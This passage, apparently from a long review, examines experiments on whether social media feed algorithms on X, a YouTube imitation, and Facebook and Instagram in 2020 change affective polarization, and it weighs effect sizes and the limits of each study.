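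Replies may explain why an algorithm promotes political posts that people would rather not see. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and asked users which values they held. Users' values correlated positively (0.30) with those expressed by the accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the values the algorithm promoted from among those accounts' posts. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

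People's likes and reposts matched their stated values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values. Since Twitter's published formula gave replies far more weight than likes, arguing with a post they dislike may lead the algorithm to show people more posts like it. The evidence for this last step is thin, because it comes from 149 people's 961 likes, reposts and replies, and few of these were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

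### How one group's clicks reorder another group's list

The people who engage most can also change what everyone else sees. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, using a small news site they built. Visitors saw ten articles about one event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. They clicked on one and reported whether they would like or share it.

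In the first experiment, which began in May 2025, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Moving an article up one position made it about 9 percent more likely to get a click. Participants favoured articles that matched their politics. People with extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they clicked, compared with 30 to 40 percent among everyone else.

Together these habits can create a feedback loop. Suppose the site ranks articles by popularity and gives a like much more weight than a click. People with extreme views give more likes, so the articles they prefer rise. Moderates then see those articles near the top and click on them more often, which pushes them higher. If the site also keeps a separate ranking for each political camp, clicks from the other camps no longer pull the list back toward the centre.

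A second experiment, with 1,534 people, used lists that changed in response to visitors' choices. In the neutral version, everyone shared one list and only clicks counted. In the engagement-driven version, the left, the centre and the right each had their own list, and a like or share added as much popularity as 100 extra clicks. After about 250 choices, the articles had these average positions, where 1 is the top:

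| | Far-left articles | Centrist articles | Far-right articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral list, shared by everyone | 6.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Engagement-driven list for the left | 4.1 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Engagement-driven list for the right | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Left-leaning and right-leaning visitors clicked about 20 percent more often on extreme articles from their own side, and most of the increase replaced clicks on centrist articles. Centrist visitors' choices of articles did not change significantly. The gap between what the left and the right read widened on vaccination, immigration and climate change, but not on gender policy.

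The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect on a real platform. A like worth 100 clicks is an extreme setting, and there were only three separate lists per topic for each version, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as one observation. The two versions also differed in personalization and the reward for likes. Only D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations separate these two factors, and in those simulations personalization did more to divide the audiences. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2 million Twitter users that found no evidence that ranking amplified members of extreme groups.

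In this experiment, "polarization" means the political distance between the articles each side clicks on, not dislike between the sides. Each person chose only one article per topic, so readers had no time to change as the lists did. The feedback loop matters mainly for the platform-wide effect. An experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds barely alters the total clicks and likes from which a platform's algorithm learns.

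### Questions by text message, five times a day

Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024), in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, looked for changes in feeling during everyday use. Between March and June 2021, they sent 252 American Twitter users five text messages a day for a week, at random times at least two hours apart. Each message linked to a survey that asked whether the person had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes, which emotions they had felt in that time, and how warmly they currently felt toward Democrats and Republicans. Participants completed 6,218 surveys and reported recent Twitter use in about a quarter of them.

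The researchers compared each person's answers after using Twitter with their answers at other times, adjusting for their answers in the previous survey. After Twitter use, the gap between the two thermometer ratings was 0.03 SD larger (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.06). If the gap has an SD of 30 degrees, that is about 1 degree. Outrage, a combination of anger, disgust and repulsion, was 0.19 SD higher. Anger may change more from hour to hour than feelings about a party do. People who rate the same two parties five times a day may also repeat their earlier answers, which would hide small changes.

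Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between them, such as age or strength of partisanship, but it does not establish causation. A bitter political story can both prompt someone to open Twitter and make them feel colder toward the other party. Someone who is already angry may open the app to vent or to distract themselves. The emotion questions covered the same half hour as the question about Twitter, so the answers do not show whether the emotion or the Twitter use came first. The study also compared using Twitter with not using it, so even a causal effect could come from the accounts people follow or the news of the day rather than the ranking. The researchers had dropped their original analysis plan and explored many associations, which is another reason to be cautious about an interval that touches zero.

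If every visit to Twitter caused a lasting increase in polarization, heavy users should by now be more polarized than light users. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, although people who retweeted often were more polarized. But with 252 participants, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 SD between people, or roughly 10 degrees on the same assumption. They could easily have missed a lasting difference of 5 degrees, and some of the people whom Twitter affected most may have stopped using it before the study began.

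## Short experiments, from one sitting to ten days

Experiments can establish whether Twitter makes people colder toward the other party because they randomly assign which posts people see. Surveys taken during ordinary use cannot establish this. According to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's research centre CSMaP, an experiment on a live platform generally requires the company's collaboration, which companies rarely give. Researchers can work without the company's help by building an imitation of the platform or by altering the real feed on its way to the user's screen.

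### From a prepared feed to people's own feeds

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) scored political posts by how strongly they promoted the eight attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues had measured in their megastudy as threats to democracy. They then showed 1,380 American partisans different versions of a feed they had prepared. Compared with a feed ordered by engagement, moving the high-scoring posts down reduced dislike of the other party by 0.25 SD, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20 SD.

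For that test, people had scored the posts by hand. Jia and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4 score them, and its scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones. In a second test, with 558 participants, moving posts down again produced a reduction of 0.25 SD.

If ratings of the other party have an SD of 25 degrees, 0.25 SD is about 6 degrees, slightly more than the average effect of a civility exercise. But these participants were reading a feed of political posts as part of a study. On a real feed, people skim, and hostile posts are mixed in with sport, jokes and advertisements.

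Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real feeds on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The manuscript that preceded the article, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes each step and gives the detailed estimates.

Participants installed a browser extension for Chrome or Edge. When someone opened X's "For You" feed, the extension caught each batch of about 35 posts before the browser displayed it and sent the text to the researchers' server. There, a small language model picked out the political posts, a category that included news and social issues as well as politicians. A larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of them. Did the post express:

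- partisan animosity, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters;
- support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other side;
- support for partisan violence, including threats and harassment;
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules;
- opposition to cooperation between the parties;
- distrust of people in general;
- social distance, meaning resistance to personal contact with the other side;
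- biased evaluation of facts, meaning scepticism toward facts that suit the other party?

Each post's score was its number of yeses, and Piccardi and colleagues flagged every post that scored four or more. The server then returned the feed, reordered or unchanged depending on the participant's group. The process added about three seconds to the feed's first load in every group, so the delay cannot explain differences between the groups.

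Flagged posts made up about a third of the political posts that X recommended and 10.6 percent of everything in the feed. The criteria most often met were social distance, biased evaluation of facts and partisan animosity, so the typical flagged post was probably a one-sided attack rather than a call for violence. The instruction for identifying biased evaluation of facts was also broad, covering posts that discuss a controversial issue from a particular political stance, as much ordinary argument does.

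Jia and colleagues found agreement between GPT-4 and human judges, but the experiment on X used GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was faster. If the model took longer than eight seconds to answer a question, the server recorded a no. Classification errors would leave some hostile posts in place and move some harmless ones, which should weaken the effects rather than create them.

### Two trials in the summer of 2024

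Piccardi and colleagues recruited American X users between July 7 and August 14, 2024, a period that included the attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. All participants identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5 percent of the posts in each person's feed were about politics or social issues, a requirement that excluded about a quarter of the people screened. The researchers paid participants $20 and told them to use X every day, only through its website. Participants knew their feeds would change but not in which direction, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

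Of the 1,662 people who qualified and answered the first survey, 1,256 finished, and two-thirds of those who finished were Democrats. Dropout rates were similar in the treated and control groups.

The researchers ran two parallel trials, each with its own control group. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven days, treated participants saw a reordered feed while the control groups kept X's original order. The final survey followed a day later.

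In the reduced-exposure trial, which 727 people finished, the server moved every flagged post down by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with a score of 5 therefore dropped 150 places. Half of all participants viewed fewer than 94 posts a day, and most would never have scrolled that far. "We didn't remove anything," Jia told Northeastern University, citing concerns about censorship. Treated participants still saw 91 percent fewer flagged posts than the control group.

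In the increased-exposure trial, which 529 people finished, the researchers could not search all of X for posts to add, so they took them from other participants' feeds. About once every 30 posts, the server inserted one of the 100 highest-scoring posts that X had recommended in the past 24 hours to participants with the same political leaning. Treated participants saw 23 percent more flagged posts than the control group.

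Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth and emotions in two ways. During the ten days, short surveys occasionally appeared in the feed, in the form of a coloured post with a slider. The final survey took place outside X. The table gives the difference between treated and control participants, with 95 percent intervals:

| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other side, in the feed (0–100) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
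| Warmth toward the other side, final survey (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |
| Anger, final survey (1–5) | −0.12 (−0.26 to 0.02) | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.17) |
| Sadness, final survey (1–5) | about 0 (−0.11 to 0.14) | +0.06 (−0.10 to 0.22) |

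People grew warmer toward the other side when they saw fewer flagged posts and colder when they saw more. In the published article, Piccardi and colleagues put both changes at more than 2 degrees, which they compare to three years of change in American affective polarization. They detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans, though trials of this size could easily miss a moderate one.

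### How firm the 2 degrees are

Each interval for warmth in the final survey nearly includes zero. The estimates also leave out people who never answered a warmth question in the feed. When Piccardi and colleagues included everyone who finished, the effects were slightly smaller, at +1.87 degrees (0.05 to 3.69) and −2.24 degrees (−4.40 to −0.08).

The researchers had aimed for samples that would detect effects of 2 and 2.5 degrees 95 percent of the time, but the intervals turned out too wide for that. With a margin of about 2 degrees on either side, a true effect of 2 degrees would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Under those conditions, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, because estimates that are small by chance fail the test, so the true change could be 1 degree.

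The effect is less likely to be zero, because two trials with different participants produced shifts in opposite directions, both as predicted, and the surveys in the feed agreed with the final ones. Participants were also probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked, 74 percent said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and a statistical model trained to guess from participants' comments who had received the changed feed did no better than chance.

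On the thermometer question, participants rated people on the other side ("Republicans" or "Democrats") rather than the parties as institutions, which makes the result more relevant to relations between citizens. But affective polarization also includes how people feel about their own side. The public data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* contain ratings of participants' own side only from before the experiment, so the change in the gap between the two ratings is unknown.

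The final survey also covered the seven other attitudes on which the researchers had scored posts, such as support for partisan violence and undemocratic practices. None changed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, although a week with fewer posts of this kind did make people a little warmer toward opponents.

The two effects were nearly equal, even though one change involved far more posts than the other. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would normally be flagged. A 91 percent cut removes roughly 15 of these a day, while a 23 percent increase adds only about 4. The added posts may have had a stronger effect individually, since the researchers drew them from the highest-scoring posts and from feeds on the reader's own side. Or the match may be a coincidence, because the intervals are wide enough for one true effect to be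 several times the other. Either way, the results do not give a reliable effect per post.

It is also uncertain which feature of the posts mattered. Moving a third of the political posts out of sight makes a feed less hostile but also less political. Moving down an equal number of civil political posts for another group could have separated the two effects. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw more posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or biased evaluation of facts ended up colder toward the other side. But people's habits influence which posts they see, so this comparison lacks the protection of random assignment.

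A platform would also want to know whether people used X less. In the 2024 manuscript, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's report on the published article, however, people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. In the manuscript, participants shown fewer hostile posts spent 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in the control group. Those shown more hostile posts spent 41 minutes, compared with 44. Because time was slightly lower than in the control group in both trials, hostility alone doesn't explain the difference well.

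### What remained the next day

The surveys appeared exactly where the extension had changed the feed. In the increased-exposure trial, a treated person might read an inserted attack and then see a question about their feelings directly below it, while a person in the control group saw the same question without the attack. In the reduced-exposure trial, only the control group had just scrolled past a flagged post. The answers therefore combine a reaction that may be seconds old with whatever had built up over previous days.

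The final survey did not capture immediate reactions to the feed, and warmth still differed by more than 2 degrees, so at least part of the change lasted about a day. But participants had already answered a warmth question about 13 times in their feeds, and those who remembered roughly where they had put the slider may have put it there again. Their final answers could therefore have repeated earlier momentary reactions.

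Anger and sadness changed clearly when measured in the feed but not in the final survey, so Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. This fits common experience, in which irritation at a post passes but an opinion of its author remains. If they are right, warmth toward the other side does not simply follow mood, because the effect on warmth was still present after the effect on mood had gone.

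The two surveys measured emotions differently, however. In the feed, people reported how angry they felt at that moment. In the final survey, they reported how often they had felt angry while reading social media over the past week, from "never" to "all the time". Someone who felt angry for a minute after each of four extra posts a day could truthfully give the same answer as before. People also remember a week's emotions imprecisely. The final survey may therefore have shown no effect because the anger was brief, or because it was too small a part of the week to change a general impression. Participants did not report how angry they felt at the time of the final survey, so we cannot tell from the results whether the anger had worn off by then.

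Dividing the final effect on warmth by the effect in the feed also does not give a reliable daily retention rate. The result is 65 percent for one trial and 97 percent for the other. At those daily rates, 5 percent or 81 percent of an effect would survive a week, and the uncertainty in all four estimates is large enough to allow almost any figure in between. In-feed results may also vary from one study to another. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reports a small overall reduction in polarization in a later multi-month test, but no effects in the test's in-feed surveys.

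Piccardi and colleagues report no survey after the one on the following day, and the public data files contain none. The file of in-feed answers doesn't include the day or time of each answer, so it can't be used to check whether the gap between the groups widened during the week. Oldemburgo de Mello, who ran the text-message study of Twitter users, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might dissipate or compound. If the rates from one-off treatments applied, the retention model would turn 2.11 degrees after a week into a sustained effect of about 3 to 5 degrees, but the experiment doesn't test whether they apply.

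### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

Critics accuse YouTube of leading people toward extreme opinions by recommending ever more of what they already watch. A filter bubble is a set of recommendations that resemble a person's previous choices, and a rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that grows more extreme. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both on a website that looked and worked like YouTube.

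They filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and YouTube's own recommendations for those videos. Each participant started with a chosen "seed" video and then picked the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of a video before skipping ahead. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The experiment varied the mix of recommended videos. In the balanced version, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and two took the opposite side. In the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. People with liberal or conservative views on the issue started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a video from a randomly chosen side. Participants answered questions about a week before the session and again immediately after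 it.

| Study | Start | Issue | People recruited | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2021 | Gun control | 2,583 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 2 | April 2022 | Minimum wage | 2,442 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 3 | April 2022 | Minimum wage | 2,826 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 4 | May 2024 | Minimum wage | 1,032 | Fixed sequence, constant or increasingly extreme |

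That makes 8,883 people in all, although exclusions reduced the first three studies to 6,044 participants in the final analysis.

The slanted version did change what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. In Study 3, moderates who began with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes more on the site when its recommendations were slanted. In Study 1, moderates who began with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less.

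Policy opinions hardly moved. Liu and colleagues averaged the policy questions into an index from 0, the most liberal position, to 1, the most conservative. Slanted recommendations had a significant effect on this index in only two groups, both in Study 3. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. Among conservatives in Study 1, the confidence interval ruled out a rightward shift of more than 0.04, equivalent to 16 percent of people moving one step on each five-point question. The researchers also found no consistent effect on trust in the media or on affective polarization.

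The method could detect changes of opinion. When the later recommendations were also slanted, moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The starting video made no clear difference when the recommendations were balanced.

Study 4 was a stronger test of the rabbit hole because participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence that stayed equally extreme throughout, and others watched one that grew more extreme. The two groups' opinions on the minimum wage did not differ, though moderates again moved modestly toward the side they had watched. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had learned something new. The researchers had to construct these sequences because they did not find increasing extremity in YouTube's own recommendations, where extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

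Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by noting that the median exposure in a decade of comparable studies in the journal *PNAS* was 101 seconds, less than a tenth as long as theirs. They also note that exposures of about a minute have changed opinions on subjects as entrenched as immigration. But many such experiments compare a persuasive message with no message, whereas both groups here watched videos from both sides. A difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is a quarter to a half of one video. The experiment gives good evidence that this much extra slant has little immediate effect, but it does not show that 23 minutes of slanted video has none.

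The researchers conclude that recommendations may polarize viewers in some cases but do not do so everywhere. They do not rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a susceptible minority too small for their samples to detect. Earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm might have been more radicalizing than the one that supplied their recommendations. Those recommendations also did not draw on each person's viewing history, and the researchers held the supply of videos fixed, although creators on the real platform respond to what the algorithm rewards.

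### Hostility, slant and the size of the change

The X and YouTube results may differ because hostile content changes feelings toward opponents, while politically slanted content mostly does not. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the X experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, thinks this helps explain why studies have had mixed results. He says experiments that change how much people see from each side often find little effect, while those that target animosity find a measurable one. This is plausible, since a video arguing that a higher minimum wage would close restaurants gives viewers a reason to oppose the policy but not necessarily to dislike its supporters.

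The setting seems less important. Jia and colleagues found a clear effect on a prepared feed, so an artificial setting does not prevent one. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudging the algorithm led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Across these and the two main experiments, changing hostility had effects both on people's own feeds and on a prepared one, while changing slant had little effect in either setting. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on one or two experiments of each kind, which also differ in other ways.

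The two teams measured different things. Liu and colleagues designed their studies mainly around policy opinions, which can stay the same while partisans grow colder toward each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for seven days rather than 23 minutes, and the cut in flagged posts was far larger than a fraction of one video. A week of heavily slanted recommendations on people's own YouTube accounts might have more effect than Liu and colleagues' treatment did, and a single sitting with three or four fewer insults might have no effect that a survey could detect.

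The two results may not conflict. In their experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues found a change of about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale, or 2 percent. Liu and colleagues calculated that their first three studies could reliably detect effects on policy opinions as small as 2 to 4 percent of the scale, depending on the study. A 2 percent effect would therefore have been at the limit of what those studies could reliably detect.

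## Three-month experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election

The experiments on X and on the imitation YouTube lasted ten days at most, too short to show how a changed feed affects people over a whole political season. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to alter the feeds of thousands of consenting users for three months around the presidential election. One experiment put posts in chronological order, another removed reshared posts, and a third showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. None detected a change in affective polarization. The conclusions we can draw depend on how large an effect each experiment could have missed and on how Facebook was ranking the control group's posts at the time.

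### How the academics and Meta divided the work

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study was a collaboration between Meta researchers and 17 academics. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose its other 15 members, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The working-paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers, describes how the teams divided the work. They designed the research together, and Meta and the survey organisation NORC collected the data. Meta wrote the code that turned the platform's raw records into usable data, the academics reviewed that code, and both teams ran analyses. The academics wrote the paper with comments from Meta, and the lead academics made the final decisions about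 the text.

The researchers also preregistered their analyses by publishing their hypotheses and methods before they had the data. This makes it hard to search through dozens of outcomes afterward and report only the interesting ones. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) adds that Meta could not block any result and did not pay the academics.

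Meta recruited participants by placing an invitation at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. Iyer reports that it went to 14.6 million Facebook users and that 193,880 of them, or 1.3 percent, consented. They agreed to let the researchers use records of their activity, and they were invited to complete five surveys. Participants could leave at any time and could withdraw their data until February 2023, when the researchers cut the link between the answers and the people who gave them. The team had also promised to stop an experiment before the election if it affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

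Participants in the experiment that Nyhan and colleagues describe were better educated than most Facebook users, used the site more, and saw more posts from their own political side. The researchers weighted the answers so that the sample resembled adult monthly users. Weighting can correct for known differences such as these, but not for whatever else led one in 75 invited people to take part.

### Putting the feed in chronological order

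Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the experiment that came closest to switching off the ranking algorithm. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, a random group of participants saw the newest posts first on Facebook or Instagram, while the control group kept the ranked feed.

Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and liked, commented and reshared less. Some of that time went to other apps. Over the whole study, they spent about 2.2 more hours on TikTok (a 36 percent increase) and 5.6 more hours on YouTube (a 20 percent increase).

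The chronological feed also reduced the share of uncivil posts people saw on Facebook by almost half. It increased the share of political posts by about 15 percent and the share of posts from sources Meta considered untrustworthy by more than two-thirds. Yet people with the chronological feed were not significantly less polarized than the control group in their feelings toward the parties or their views on policy. The two groups also had similar knowledge of the news and were about equally likely to vote.

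A chronological feed therefore combines several treatments, and their effects on feelings could cancel out. Suppose people spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and so saw 20 percent fewer posts. Even if political posts made up a 15 percent larger share of the feed, people would see 8 percent fewer of them. They would also see about 60 percent fewer uncivil posts but 35 percent more posts from untrustworthy sources. If the drop in incivility warmed them toward the other party by 1.5 degrees and the extra rumours about a stolen election cooled them by the same amount, a survey would show no change.

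A government deciding whether to require chronological feeds needs to know the combined effect. That effect is much less useful for learning whether hostile posts make people colder toward the other party, because the experiment never changed hostility alone. Ranking also remained part of participants' surroundings, since their friends still had ranked feeds and participants moved some of the time they saved to TikTok and YouTube, which also choose what to show people.

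### Removing reshared posts

In the second experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts, whether from friends, groups or pages, from the Facebook feeds of randomly selected users for three months. Posts go viral through resharing, so the researchers expected this change to show people less inflammatory content and reduce polarization.

Removing reshares cut friends' share of the feed by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups and pages filled the gap. People saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. But the treatment hardly changed the political balance of the feed. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 51.1 percent of the feed, and posts from the other side from 20.7 to 19.7 percent.

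Removing reshares barely reduced the time participants spent on Facebook. The control group spent 73 percent more time there than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64 percent more, a reduction of about 5 percent. This experiment is therefore easier to interpret than the chronological one, because the change in content came without a large drop in use. Again, the researchers found no significant difference in affective polarization. Participants without reshares did know less about recent news, apparently because reshares had carried useful information as well as provocation. It is uncertain whether the same would be true of Facebook users in general.

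### Reducing posts from like-minded sources

The third experiment tested the idea that social media polarizes people by surrounding them with others who agree with them. Nyhan and colleagues used a Facebook classifier that estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and scored each page or group by its audience's average. For three months, Facebook lowered the feed ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups on a participant's own side, even when the posts weren't political. The researchers chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with almost nothing to read.

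The sample contained 23,377 people, about half of them in the treatment group. On a typical day, a person in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. A person in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. The treatment reduced the like-minded share of the feed from 53.7 to 36.2 percent and raised the other side's share from 20.7 to 27.9 percent. Sources with no clear leaning accounted for the rest of the difference.

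Treated people compensated a little by reacting to or commenting on a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw and engaging with a smaller share of the posts they saw from the other side. Their time on Facebook did not change significantly.

The next table compares what the three treatments did on Facebook.

| | Control group | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
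|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of posts from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources, as a share of the feed | – | Up by more than two-thirds | Down | Down by about a quarter |
| Time on Facebook | – | Much less | About 5% less | No clear change |
| Affective polarization | – | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

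The control figures are identical in all three experiments, so the researchers probably used one control group for all of them. If so, the three null results are less independent than they look. A control group that happened to be slightly less polarized than the rest would have hidden a benefit in all three comparisons.

The like-minded experiment changed the slant of people's feeds far more than it changed how hostile those feeds were. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw, or by 1.24 a day. On X, Piccardi and colleagues removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day from shorter feeds. Their definition of hostility was different and probably broader, but the gap is still large. Most of the posts Facebook demoted were also not political. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median user saw, so a drop of 51 like-minded posts a day might include three or four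 about politics. The null result fits the shorter experiments, in which changing slant had little effect on feelings.

### How large an effect the null results exclude

Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main attitudes, including affective polarization. For affective polarization and six of the others, the estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 SD in either direction, and the researchers could rule out effects beyond 0.1 SD. The exception was the measure of votes and views of the candidates.

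Assuming an SD of 30 degrees, as in earlier examples, the estimated effect on affective polarization was less than 1 degree, and the experiment ruled out changes of more than 3 degrees. The 30-degree assumption can be checked by comparing two estimates of long-term growth in polarization. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues) cites an estimate that American affective polarization has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At 30 degrees per SD, that is 0.63 degrees a year, close to the 0.68 degrees a year that Tyler and Iyengar's uncorrected figures imply for 1980 to 2020.

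| Effect in SD | Approximate degrees | Equivalent in years of the American trend | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Smallest effect on affective polarization that the like-minded experiment could reliably detect among its participants |
| 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.4 | Largest of the seven estimates in that experiment |
| 0.043 | 1.3 | 2.0 | Limit in the experiment on political advertising |
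| 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 | Limit for those seven outcomes in the like-minded experiment |

A 2-degree change in warmth toward the other party, as large as the effect on X, is unlikely among participants in the like-minded experiment. With no change in warmth toward one's own party, this would be an effect of about 0.07 SD, which the 0.1 SD limit alone does not exclude. But the experiment could detect much smaller effects among participants. Weighting the answers to represent all Facebook users makes the estimates less precise, though Nyhan and colleagues obtained very similar results with and without it.

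The limits in the table do not apply to the chronological and reshare experiments, whose estimates may be less precise.

An average near zero could also hide large effects on a few people. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and previous exposure to like-minded posts, among other characteristics. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Estimates for small subgroups are imprecise, so these results are better evidence against a strong effect on a large group, such as all conservatives, than against a strong effect on a few thousand people in extreme echo chambers.

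The final surveys ran from November 4 to 18 and from December 9 to 23, while the feeds were still altered, so the experiment measured the effect of a continuing change six to thirteen weeks after it began. If effects on attitudes fade as fast as they did in the megastudy of civility treatments, with a weekly retention rate of 0.57, the effect would have reached at least 96 percent of its plateau by the first of these surveys. With a retention rate of 0.9, it would have reached only 46 to 74 percent. Even then, an observed effect of less than 1 degree implies a plateau of about 2 degrees at most, if the feeds' weekly influence on attitudes stays the same.

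The like-minded experiment could have missed a slower process. Three months of the American trend amount to about 0.005 SD, or 0.16 degrees, roughly a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. Even if like-minded posts had caused the whole trend by adding a tiny permanent amount each month, removing some of them for three months would have produced no visible result. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the effect of years of use before the experiment, though they found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook. They reduced like-minded posts because increasing them might have harmed participants, and they warn that an increase could have a stronger effect. One of the project's researchers says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that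 social media may have created polarization in the past even if changing it now would not undo the damage.

### Later experiments from the same project

The project has continued to publish results from 2020. A study of people who left the platforms for six weeks appeared in 2024, followed by two more experiments on feed content.

Allcott and colleagues replaced all political advertisements in some people's feeds with other advertisements for the six weeks before the election. With 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, they could exclude effects on affective polarization larger than 0.043 SD. However, the treatment was small because the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week, and half saw nine or fewer. Campaigns also showed most presidential advertisements to their own supporters, often to ask for money, so these advertisements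 may have had little effect on how anyone felt about the other party.

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) tested removing sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu describes the experiment in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months, half of nearly 16,000 participants had these sources removed from their feeds, which reduced their exposure by about 70 percent. None of the ten outcomes changed, including polarization, belief in false claims and trust in the media. The estimates for people who normally saw the most misinformation also showed no effect, but were less precise.

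If removing most posts from untrustworthy sources does not make people measurably warmer, the two-thirds increase in such posts in the chronological feed probably did not make them much colder. That makes it less likely that misinformation cancelled out a large benefit from lower incivility, though other changes, such as the larger share of political posts, could still have done so. Rizoiu gives reasons to be cautious about the new result. Facebook users in the experiment lost only about three of their 250 daily posts, and a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so misleading posts from undetected sources stayed in the feed.

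Another recent paper from the project, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), estimates that networks of accounts with false identities reached at least 37 million American Facebook users. The paper concerns the networks' reach rather than how those users came to feel about the parties.

### Emergency changes to the control group's feed

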